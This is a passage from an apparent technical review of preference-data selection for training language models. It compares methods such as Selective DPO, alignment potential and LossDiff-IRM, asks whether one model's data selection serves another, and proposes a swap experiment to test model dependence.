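A pair may also be less useful if its responses differ in facts that the model doesn't know. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write several biographies of each famous person on a list. They scored each biography by the share of its facts that an outside source supported, and made the more accurate one in each pair the chosen response. They sorted the pairs by their gap in accuracy into three equal-sized groups (up to 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and above 0.2) and trained the model with DPO on each group.

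On questions unlike those in training, the middle group did better than the third group, which had the widest gap, so a wider gap doesn't always make a better pair. Yuan and colleagues suggest that preference training mainly brings out knowledge a model already has, whereas the outside source shows only which facts are true. A pair with a wide gap might then reward the model for stating facts it could only guess. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the groups differ in accuracy, not in what the model knew. Difficulty may work in a similar way, as with the addition problem that was too hard for a smaller model.

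In the same study, Yuan and colleagues tried to use the model's knowledge more directly. They split the biographies into single facts and asked the model several times whether each was true. If its answers varied, they counted the fact as partly known and made a new pair from a right and a wrong answer. Adding about 2,000 of these pairs raised the average score over four tests from 62.8 to 65.1 for LLaMA-2 and from 72.6 to 76.2 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Partly known facts from a trivia dataset helped less. Both sets contained only partly known facts, so the comparison shows that the topic matters but doesn't test whether partial knowledge does.

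Training on the original biography pairs also affected the two models differently. DPO made both write more accurate biographies, but on questions with a false premise, it raised LLaMA-2's accuracy from 23% to 36% and lowered LLaMA-3's from 83% to 56%. Each model trained on biographies it had written itself, so the cause could be the different pairs or the different models. LLaMA-3's accuracy also had more room to fall because it started much higher.

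### A parallel result for reward models

Researchers usually rank reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they order correctly. This assumes that the most accurate reward model is best for training every language model, much as filtering preference data assumes that a good pair is good for every model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the assumption about reward models can fail in the older procedure based on reinforcement learning.

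Their argument rests on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses that a language model is likely to write. If y and z are two responses sampled from the model for the same prompt, then

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(z))²

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to one excellent response and 0 to everything else. If a language model writes this response half the time, the variance of its scores is 0.25. If another writes it once in 4,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.00025. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the second language model's responses will rarely differ in score, so it will have little to learn from.

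The first theorem shows that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is 1,000 times smaller for the second model, so the minimum time is 10 times longer, other things being equal. When all the likely responses have nearly the same score, shifting probability between them barely changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero. The main part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are also close to zero, so the gradient can't grow quickly and training stays slow for a long time.

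Razin and colleagues show that different language models can need different reward models. They construct a case with two excellent responses, P and Q. One reward model gives a high score only to P, and the other only to Q. Some language models almost never write Q, and others almost never write P. Each reward model quickly improves the language models that already write the response it scores highly, but can take arbitrarily long to improve the others. All the language models start with the same average true reward, so the result can't be due to some of them being better at the start. The proof assumes that every response has its own adjustable score and that the gradients are exact, neither of which is true of real language models. It also shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

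Experiments suggest that the best reward model can depend on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues took four public reward models with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, and used each to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families on UltraFeedback prompts. They used a fifth reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. Over three runs per combination, the reward model that produced the largest true improvement varied between language models and was not always the most accurate. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own scores, but its inaccuracy kept it from producing the largest true improvement.

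The formula for reward variance also connects this result to preference pairs, because the difference r(y) − r(z) is, up to its sign, the explicit margin of a pair whose responses both come from the language model. Margins under the same reward model may therefore be wide in one model's on-policy pairs and hardly ever wide in another's. The theorem doesn't apply directly to fixed off-policy pairs. Reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from a response the model almost never writes, whereas DPO gives a pair containing that response the same initial weight as any other.

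## How far models agree, and whether one model's selection serves another

The same preference pair can affect two models differently, but knowing the mechanisms isn't enough to tell how often this happens or how much it matters. If most pairs are worth nearly the same to every model, a team can use another team's selection with little loss in performance. Researchers have tested this by comparing scores for the same pairs across models and, more directly, by training one model on data chosen with another and measuring how much worse it does than with its own selection. Most of the training tests used data other than preference pairs.

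### The order in which models learn pairs

Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by how long a model takes to learn it. The learned step is the first training step after which the pair's implicit reward margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. They computed it only for held-out pairs, so it measures how soon training on other pairs generalizes to this one and doesn't depend on when the pair came up in training.

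They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different samples of the data, and followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback-Binarized through all 40 runs. They report that the pairs were learned in a consistent order across models, training samples and random seeds. The strength of the agreement between models is hard to judge because they plot the correlations between runs as a heat map and give no average for runs of different models. In the caption, they claim consistency only for runs of the same model, but in the text they extend the claim to different models.

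For each of the four models, Gao and colleagues report a correlation between 0.92 and 0.93 for two measures of a pair's difficulty, the learned step and the validation loss. Finding the learned step means evaluating the model after every update, which is too slow for a large dataset, and the validation loss takes less computation. To calculate it, they split the data at random into two halves, train a copy of the model with DPO on each half, and compute each pair's DPO loss under the copy that was not trained on it. They do this for three random splits and average the three losses. The correlations show that the validation loss ranks pairs almost as the learned step does for the same model. They do not measure agreement between models, and two models could still rank the pairs differently.

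Some of the agreement between models probably comes from the dataset. Gao and colleagues show the easiest and hardest pairs for Mistral-7B in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a set of about 7,000 preference pairs. In the three easiest, the rejected response has a giggling, childlike voice and the chosen one is plain. In one of the hardest, about World Cup tickets, the chosen response is gushing and the rejected one is just "Yes." A model of any size that has learned from other pairs to avoid this voice will get the World Cup pair wrong. By either measure, a held-out pair is difficult if it contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. If UltraFeedback has similar patterns, models trained on it would agree about such pairs even if they had little else in common.

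To test whether an outside score could find the difficult pairs just as well, Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups and compared their lengths, their scores from a reward model called ArmoRM and their GPT-4 ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative margins, but the groups overlapped too much for any of these features to identify the difficult pairs. Models may therefore agree about something in the data that the usual filters miss.

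Gao and colleagues also found that pairs that are easy for a small model are likely to be easy for a larger one. They compared Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and counted as easy the 63.7%, 71.2% and 81.3% of pairs, respectively, with the lowest validation loss. Because these shares are so large, much of the overlap would be expected by chance. If the smallest and largest models had unrelated rankings, about 81% of the pairs that were easy for the smallest would still be easy for the largest. Only overlap above that level would show that the rankings are similar.

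### Model size and the point where harm begins

Agreement about difficulty matters for selection only if difficulty affects training value. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does by training SFT versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on both Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and UltraFeedback-Binarized. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to difficult, or only the easiest 60% (Argilla) or 50% (UltraFeedback) in random order. On both datasets, all four models did better without the difficult pairs, and the order made little difference once those pairs were removed. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Each model had its own difficulty ranking, so these results don't show that the same pairs harmed all four.

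Difficult pairs could do harm because their labels are wrong, rather than because of the model being trained. Flipping the labels of all the hardest pairs did not help, but that test could miss the problem if only a minority of the labels were wrong. Flipping only the labels that ArmoRM disagrees with is more careful, but on UltraFeedback it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. ArmoRM also makes mistakes, so some wrong labels must have remained. Difficult pairs also did more damage on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla set. Wrong labels probably cause some of the harm, but the corrections provide no evidence that they cause most of it.

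Gao and colleagues tested two other explanations for the decline in performance, using Mistral-7B and the Argilla data. One was that a model moving from easy pairs to difficult ones forgets what it learned from the easy ones, but performance still fell when they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch. The other was that the learning rate was wrong for the difficult pairs, but neither raising nor lowering it prevented or delayed the decline.

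They think instead that the difficult pairs are beyond the model's capacity. If so, a larger model should be able to use more of them. They trained the three Qwen-2.5 models on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to difficult for each model, with ten runs per model. At various points in training, they used ArmoRM to compare the model's answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. A parabola fitted to the win rates peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. The peaks for the smallest and largest models are roughly 1,200 pairs apart.

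This is the best evidence from preference pairs that the useful amount of data depends on the model, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. A parabola is symmetric around its peak, so a slow rise followed by a sharp fall would shift the estimate. The data were also sorted by difficulty, so models reached the difficult pairs only after more training steps, and larger models may tolerate longer training rather than harder pairs. The learning-rate test is evidence against this, because a higher rate should have made the decline start earlier and did not, but that test used only one model. Training models of each size on random samples with different numbers of pairs would separate the two explanations.

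If all three models shared one ranking, their peaks would fall at different cutoffs in it. A selection made for a small model would be safe for a larger one but would leave out pairs the larger model could still use. Selecting for the larger model would include pairs that harm the smaller one. Using the smaller model's selection would therefore be less risky, and it would also be cheaper to produce.

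Gao and colleagues trained the 7-billion model on pairs ranked by the 3-billion model. It gained moderately, but slightly less than with its own ranking. So the two models don't seem to share exactly the same order, unless the smaller model measures that order less accurately. Accuracy does matter, since averaging the validation loss over more trained copies improved the results. Training the 3-billion model on the larger model's ranking would help to decide between these explanations. It should do better than with its own ranking if the larger model's ranking is more accurate, and worse if the two models need different pairs.

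### Selections borrowed from other models

Other researchers have tested borrowed selections on larger amounts of data, though none of the following tests used preference pairs. In *BLADE*, Wang and colleagues kept 60% of the tokens in a set of web text about mathematics. Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 32.3 with randomly sampled text, 37.2 with the selection made for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and 43.8 with its own selection. The borrowed selection therefore gave about 43% of the gain over random text that Llama's own selection gave. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it gave only about a quarter of the gain, with scores of 17.3 for random text, 23.3 for the borrowed selection and 40.4 for Llama's own.

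Wang and colleagues suggest that the small model may treat hard text as noise even when a larger model could learn from it. This fits Gao and colleagues' account of difficulty, but timing could also explain part of the gap. BLADE chooses tokens during training, favoring those on which the model's loss is higher than that of a second copy also trained on validation data. It renews this copy every 1,000 steps. When Llama2-7B reuses TinyLlama's tokens, it trains on text chosen for a weaker model at each stage of that model's progress. The 43% might be higher for a method that chooses all its data before training.

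*SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exchanged selections between models in both directions, using ordinary instructions with example answers. Its method favors examples whose gradients point in directions missing from the selected set, and penalizes those whose gradients oppose the set's average direction. It kept 10% of a pool of 97,500 examples on mathematics, code and general topics. The table shows average scores on GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

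| Model trained | Chosen with Qwen2-0.5B | Chosen with Qwen2-7B | Chosen with LLaMA2-7B | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.6 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 51.1 |

Each of the 7-billion-parameter models did best with its own selection. Qwen2-7B lost 1.1 points when trained on LLaMA2-7B's selection, and LLaMA2-7B lost 0.7 points when trained on Qwen2-7B's. In the paper's main results, a random 10% of the data gave average scores of 64.7 for Qwen and 23.6 for LLaMA. Using the other model's selection was therefore still better than choosing at random for Qwen, but not for LLaMA.

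These differences are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so solving one more raises the three-test average by 0.2 points. Chang and colleagues also average their scores over three runs but don't say how much the runs varied. The result for Qwen2-7B is the more reliable of the two, because the selections made with Qwen models beat the one made with LLaMA under all three training schedules. Chang and colleagues conclude that selections transfer poorly between architectures, but LLaMA2-70B scored higher with either Qwen selection than with the one from its own family.

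Within the Qwen family, selecting data with the 7-billion-parameter model instead of the 0.5-billion one changed results by at most 0.3 points, even for a model with 72 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with BLADE, where a larger model scored more than 6 points lower when trained on a small model's selection. One possible reason is that Chang and colleagues' method selects for variety, which may depend less on the selecting model's size than difficulty does.

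Chang and colleagues' results also show why researchers need to train on a borrowed selection rather than count shared examples. Their selection shared only 3% of its examples with that of an older method, IFD, less than the 10% expected by chance. Yet for both Qwen2-7B and LLaMA2-7B, training on the two subsets gave average scores within three points of each other on eight benchmarks. A model can apparently learn much the same things from many different subsets. The partial overlaps between the TIF selections for different models therefore don't show that any of those models would do badly with another's selection.

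In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), a different group from the one behind TIF, split data selection into two decisions. Their method first decides how many examples to take from each domain, then takes the most valuable ones within it. They chose 1,000 examples from 50,000 instruction-answer pairs in eight domains, including mathematics, code and dialogue. They measured the result by the proportional fall in loss on held-out examples, so a negative score means that training made the model worse.

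Zhang, Wang and Li found that a selection of examples made for Qwen3-8B gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct no significant gain over a baseline that took equal numbers from every domain (a difference of −0.030, p = 0.45). They then kept the number of examples per domain from Qwen's selection but used Llama to rank the examples within each domain, which beat the baseline by 0.091 (p = 0.0067). The mixture of domains therefore carried over between the models, but the ranking of individual examples did not. For preference data, the ranking is the part that corresponds to the quality of a single pair.

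They also tested a simpler rule that ignores domains and takes the 1,000 examples with the highest measured value for Qwen. Qwen scored 0.603 after training on these, compared with 0.549 after training on a random 1,000. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.076 after training on random examples but −0.203 after training on the ones selected for Qwen, which is worse than no training at all. This contrast between the models is much clearer than the one on Vicuna-Bench that the 2025 paper on TIF cites for preference pairs.

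The harm to Llama-3.2-3B was much smaller when the rule chose 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, with its score rising from −0.203 to −0.019. Size may matter more than family here, because the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did gain from a selection made for Qwen3-8B with the domain-based method, beating the equal split by 0.070 (p = 0.011). Examples chosen for a model with 8 billion parameters may be too difficult for one with 3 billion, as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' account. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, however, Qwen2-0.5B lost only 0.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model's selection.

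Even a little training may change which data suit a model. *Data-DPO* selects ordinary fine-tuning examples, not preference pairs, for models that handle images and text. It measures how much one training step lowers the loss on each example. Selection worked consistently better when this measurement came from the original model than when it came from a copy already trained on 5% of the data. If the same holds for preference pairs, it is a problem for methods that use the implicit reward margin, because they have to take their scores from a partly trained copy.

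Training a model on preference pairs selected for another will probably do less harm than these results suggest. Zhang, Wang and Li kept 2% of their data and Chang and colleagues kept 10%, so two selections could easily have no overlap. Selection rules for preference pairs often keep half the data or more, so most of the pairs selected for one model may also be selected for another.

### Hidden signals

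Training data can also affect a model in ways that a reader of the data would not notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that traits can pass from one model to another through data the first model generated, but mostly when the two share a base model. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of selected subsets of preference data carried over to different models. The second result is more relevant here because it concerns the choice of preference pairs. It suggests that the same selection can have some of the same effects on quite different models.

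But preference data that changes models' behavior in the same way may not help them all equally. Pairs that encourage longer answers might improve a terse model and make a wordy one worse. Researchers would have to measure each model's performance after training, as well as whether its behavior changed in the same way.

### A swap experiment

The most direct test is to select one dataset for model A and one for model B, then train each model separately on each selection. Each model should also be trained on a random subset of the same size. Both selections should use the same rule and validation pairs, and the judge that compares the trained models should not have been used to choose the data.

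Write Y(A, b) for the performance of model A on the selection made for model B, and so on. The advantage of having one's own selection, added up over the two models, is

contrast = [ Y(A, a) − Y(A, b) ] + [ Y(B, b) − Y(B, a) ]

If A is the stronger model, both terms in the first bracket rise by the same amount, and the effect cancels. If the selection made for A is better for both models by the same amount, the first bracket rises and the second falls equally, so the contrast stays at zero. The table gives invented win rates for three possible outcomes.

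| Outcome | A on A's | A on B's | A on random | B on A's | B on B's | B on random | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selections equally good | 76 | 76 | 70 | 66 | 66 | 60 | 0 |
| A's selection better for both | 76 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 0 |
| Crossover | 76 | 73 | 70 | 63 | 66 | 60 | 6 |

In the second outcome, A does better with its own selection, which could look like evidence for model dependence if nobody had trained B. One-way tests, such as those in BLADE and with Gao and colleagues' 3-billion model, have this weakness. The larger model may do better with its own selection because that selection is better for every model. In the third outcome, each model does best with its own selection, which a difference in overall quality can't explain. Each model still gains 3 points over the random subset when trained on the other's selection, half of what it gains from its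 own.

A positive contrast without a crossover would be weaker evidence. In the TIF experiments, preference training changed Llama-3.1-8B's win rate much more than Qwen3-8B-Base's, so the same improvement in data may produce a larger gain for Llama. The contrast could then be positive even if both models did better with the same selection. This difference in sensitivity can't produce a crossover, because it affects how much a model's scores change, not which selection the model does better with.

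Chang and colleagues' exchange between Qwen2-7B and LLaMA2-7B is close to this design, and it produced a crossover, with a contrast of 1.1 + 0.7 = 1.8 points. But the data were instructions with answers, and a contrast this small is hard to distinguish from noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and each of the four combinations has n runs, the standard error of the contrast is 2s/√n. With s at 2 points and four runs per combination, the standard error is 2 points, so the invented crossover of 6 would be clear but one of 1.8 would not. For 1.8 to be twice the standard error, each combination would need about 20 runs.

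The random seed should vary in the selection as well as in the training, because otherwise one unlucky selection could lower the results of every run that uses it. It would also help to train model A on a second selection of its own, made with a new seed. If A does no worse with B's selection than with its own second selection, the differences between the selections are probably noise.

The experiment takes modest compute for models of this size. Two models, three datasets and four seeds make 24 training runs. Gao and colleagues estimate that their whole procedure, including training the copies used for ranking, takes about eight hours on one H100 graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even if every run took that long, the total would be under 200 hours.

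Because all the subsets are the same size, the experiment tests whether the models need different pairs, but could miss a difference in how many they need. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in number may be the larger one. To test this, researchers could rank the pairs once, by averaging the validation losses of a 3-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model, then train each model once on the easiest 64% and once on the easiest 81%. If the small model does better with 64% and the large one with 81%, a single ranking could serve both, but each would need its own cutoff.

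## Whether model-dependent rules select better than model-independent ones

A team that can't run a swap experiment will usually pick a published selection rule based on its benchmark results. Selective DPO, alignment potential and LossDiff-IRM all compute their scores from the model that will be trained, and they did well in the papers that introduced them. But some filters that don't use the model also beat training on the full data. Few researchers have tested whether the model's own scores add anything, which requires using both kinds of rule to select the same number of pairs from the same dataset, then training the same model in the same way on each selection.

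### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned their finding that difficult pairs do harm into a selection rule. They rank the pairs by validation loss, their measure of difficulty:

validation loss = average of −log σ(margin) over three copies of the model trained on other pairs

They then keep the easiest half and train the SFT model on it with DPO, from easiest to hardest. The rule therefore keeps pairs that the model gets right after learning from other pairs.

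The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after training on UltraFeedback-Binarized. SimPO and WPO are variants of DPO. SimPO has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. WPO gives some pairs more weight than others.

| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
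|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO in raw win rate by 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. Correcting for length reduced the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, so longer answers seem to account for a quarter to a third of the improvement. Gao and colleagues suspect that a bias in the data causes the preference for longer answers, but leave the question to future work.

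They chose to use half the data after seeing how four models did on the same AlpacaEval prompts, which slightly favors their method. But the win rate also rose on Arena-Hard, a separate set of 500 difficult prompts, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

Most of the baselines in this comparison change the loss rather than the data. The closest to a model-independent filter flips the labels that the reward model ArmoRM disagrees with, and it hardly helped. The results are good evidence that leaving out difficult pairs can work, but they don't rule out that a reward model could have picked an equally good half of the pairs.

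The rule can also discard pairs that a team needs for another purpose. On the math problems of GSM8K, Mistral scored 40.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to the rule removing many math pairs, which tend to be difficult, and to the trained model often giving correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring script did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6. The other three models scored between 1 and 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

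### Alignment potential

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a conflict between two common rules for selecting preference pairs. One keeps pairs with a wide explicit margin, because the reward model scores one response clearly higher than the other. The other keeps pairs with a narrow implicit margin, because the model being trained doesn't yet distinguish the responses clearly. The rules therefore disagree about pairs in which both margins are wide.

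In the derivation of DPO, the ideal model's implicit margin equals the explicit margin. The gap between the two therefore measures how much the model still has to learn from a pair, and Huang and colleagues use it as their score:

alignment potential = |explicit margin| / s₁ − α × |implicit margin| / s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two margins over the dataset, used to put the margins on the same scale, and α sets the weight of the model's margin. DPO's implicit margin is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's version, the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses, which needs no preliminary training.

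One of their examples is the question of whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same thing. The explicit margin is 6.9 and the implicit one 6.3 (before scaling by s₁, s₂ and α), so the potential is only 0.6, which means the model already prefers the chosen response about as strongly as it should.

The absolute values guard against bad labels. In another example, the reward model favored a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model favored the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the rule would rank this mislabeled pair highly. With them, the score is 0.7, below average. GPT-4 agreed with the labels of the top-scoring pairs more often when the score included the absolute values. However, the rule also excludes pairs on which the language model is confident and wrong, and some of those may be the pairs the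 model most needs.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, using pairs that each model had written and the reward model ArmoRM had labeled. They trained each model with SimPO on 40% of its pairs (about 24,000), chosen at random, by wide explicit margin, by narrow implicit margin or by alignment potential, which combines the two margins. Alignment potential gave the best results on both models. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also did best when another reward model labeled Llama's pairs and when DPO replaced SimPO for Gemma.

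This design is clean because only the selection changes, but the weight α complicates the result. When α is zero, the ranking is the same as a ranking by explicit margin alone, and when α is very large, it is the same as a ranking by narrow implicit margin alone. A well-tuned mixture should therefore rarely do worse than either. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune α as a limitation, and their values range from 0.5 to 5 between experiments.

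In a larger experiment, the models rewrote prompts to create new data, and either alignment potential or the explicit margin selected 10,000 of the new pairs to add to the training set. Alignment potential, which uses the model's own score, did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its lead in length-controlled win rate was 2.9 points (DPO) and 2.6 points (SimPO) for Llama, but only 0.6 and 0.1 for Gemma.

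Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap between current and target margins takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. Suppose a prompt has n possible responses, and V is the variance of the errors in the model's rewards for them. With the best learning rate, a step on two responses moves both errors to their average, which lowers V by the squared difference between the errors divided by 2n. That squared difference averages 2V for random responses but is at least 4V for the two with the most extreme errors, so V falls at least twice as fast. The proof assumes that each response has its own parameter and that the target rewards are right. It also assumes that the sampler picks a new pair after every step, whereas in practice the rule ranks all the pairs once, before training.

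### LossDiff-IRM

Zhang and colleagues designed LossDiff-IRM as a fast approximation to TIF, their rule for keeping pairs with middling influence. They first train the SFT model on the training pairs for a short stage, such as one epoch, and train an auxiliary model on the validation pairs. For each training pair they then compute two numbers. The loss difference is

LossDiff = loss under the current model − loss under the auxiliary model

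and the other number is the implicit reward margin (IRM) under the current model. They keep a pair only if both numbers fall in the middle of their ranges:

ξ₁ < LossDiff < ξ₂ and τ₁ < IRM < τ₂

The cutoffs are percentiles. Finally, they train the model on the selected pairs for two epochs.

A first-order Taylor expansion links the loss difference to influence. Assume that the auxiliary model is the current model after a single step on the validation pairs, with learning rate η. Its parameters have then changed by −η × (validation gradient), and the loss on a training pair has changed by about

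(gradient of the pair) · (change in parameters) = −η × (gradient of the pair) · (validation gradient)

The loss difference is the negative of this quantity. It therefore equals η times the influence score if that score leaves out curvature, as theirs does. In the earlier invented example, a step on the training pair lowered model A's validation loss by 0.3. A step of the same size on the validation pairs would also lower the training pair's loss by 0.3, because the dot product of the two gradients is the same in either order.

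The approximation assumes that the auxiliary model takes one training step, but the real one takes many. Zhang and colleagues argue that the approximation still holds, because preference training penalizes models for moving far from the reference model. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the correlation between loss difference and influence reached 0.77. The implicit margin has only empirical support. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B but had fallen to 0.06 after five epochs, probably because training increases the number of well-learned pairs, which have almost no influence however large their margins are. For 5,000 pairs and Llama-3.2-1B, computing exact influence took about ten hours on one graphics processor, whereas LossDiff-IRM took five minutes.

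The table shows each model's win rate against its own SFT version on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, after DPO on UltraFeedback-Binarized. Qwen3-32B judged the two larger models, and GLM-4-Plus judged the Pythia models. The reward-model filter keeps the pairs with the best explicit margins. The filter, the random subset and LossDiff-IRM all keep the same share of the data.

| Model | Share kept | All data | Random subset | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
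|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM scored highest for every model, on average 9.4 points above training on the full data. The reward-model filter, which ignores the model being trained, scored 5.3 points above the same baseline, a gain more than half as large as LossDiff-IRM's. Its reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have come closer to LossDiff-IRM.

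The gains that Zhang and colleagues report look larger because they are relative. They divide the gain in win rate on each of four benchmarks (the UltraFeedback test prompts, AlpacaEval, Vicuna-Bench and Arena-Hard) by the win rate with full data, then average the four ratios. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, they report an average improvement of 11.42%, while the average win rate rose 8.8 percentage points, from 77.8% to 86.6%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, they report 15.14%, but the same calculation on their published win rates gives 11.2%, and the average win rate rose 6.9 points.

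### Where the gain of LossDiff-IRM comes from

LossDiff-IRM also uses the validation pairs, which the reward-model filter does not. Zhang and colleagues tested each score on its own, and their results suggest that using these pairs matters. The table shows win rates averaged over the three benchmarks other than Arena-Hard.

| Model | All data | Implicit margin only | Loss difference only | Both |
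|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.5 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.4 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

The implicit margin depends on the model but not on the validation pairs. Selecting data by this margin alone helped Pythia-2.8B and the two smaller Pythia models, but for the two larger models, Llama and Qwen3, it did only about as well as using the full data. Most of the gain for those two came with the score that uses the validation pairs.

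LossDiff-IRM's advantage over the reward-model filter seems to require good validation labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of those labels, LossDiff-IRM averaged 79.4% for Llama and 66.0% for Qwen3 on the same three benchmarks. These averages were still higher than those from training on all the data, but slightly lower than the filter's 81.1% and 66.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned the cutoffs. They tried removing 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs from both ends of each score, for 16 combinations, and plotted the results on the same benchmarks they used to compare methods. If 16 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The other filters kept the same share of pairs as LossDiff-IRM, rather than a share tuned for each filter.

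LossDiff-IRM did not always beat other rules that use the model. For Llama, it beat both alignment potential and RS-DPO (which builds new pairs from the SFT model's own responses) on all four benchmarks. For Qwen3, it lost on three of them. It scored 67.3% against alignment potential's 67.8% on the UltraFeedback test prompts, and it trailed RS-DPO by 71.5% to 74.1% on AlpacaEval and by 67.2% to 71.9% on Vicuna-Bench.

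Zhang and colleagues take the strength of these two rivals as support for model dependence, since both involve the model. The comparison with the plain reward-model filter is less favorable, because alignment potential beat the filter by 0.6 to 3.7 points on the three benchmarks for Qwen3 but lost by 2.2 to 2.9 points for Llama. Alignment potential is an explicit margin with a correction for the model, so in this test the correction helped Qwen3 and hurt Llama. A different α might have changed that result.

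### Conflicting advice about margins

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe Deng and colleagues' *Less is More* (2025) as one of several papers that keep pairs with large margins and discard the rest. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead favors pairs with small implicit gaps. Pang and colleagues propose keeping pairs with small explicit margins but training on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps in GPT-4's ratings, then fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest gaps.

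Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, look at all the responses to a prompt. They score each response and compute

quality = mean of the scores

variability = average of (score − mean)²

With only two responses, the variability is a quarter of the squared gap, so low variability means a small explicit margin. They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variability, split the rest by quality, and recommend the high-quality group.

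| Study | Pairs to keep | Models | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Large implicit margin under copies trained on other pairs | Four models, 7–9 billion parameters | UltraFeedback, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | Better than all pairs |
| Huang and colleagues | Large explicit and small implicit margin | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it | Each model's own responses | Better than random or either margin alone |
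| Zhang and colleagues | Middling implicit margin and loss difference | Five models, 410 million to 8 billion | UltraFeedback | Better than all pairs, usually better than large explicit margins |
| Pang and colleagues | Large explicit margin for DPO, small for fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B | UltraFeedback (all three), Argilla-dpo-mix-7k (Llama) | Higher length-controlled win rate than DPO |
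| Lee and colleagues | Low variability, high quality | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | Better than all pairs with SimPO, not with DPO |

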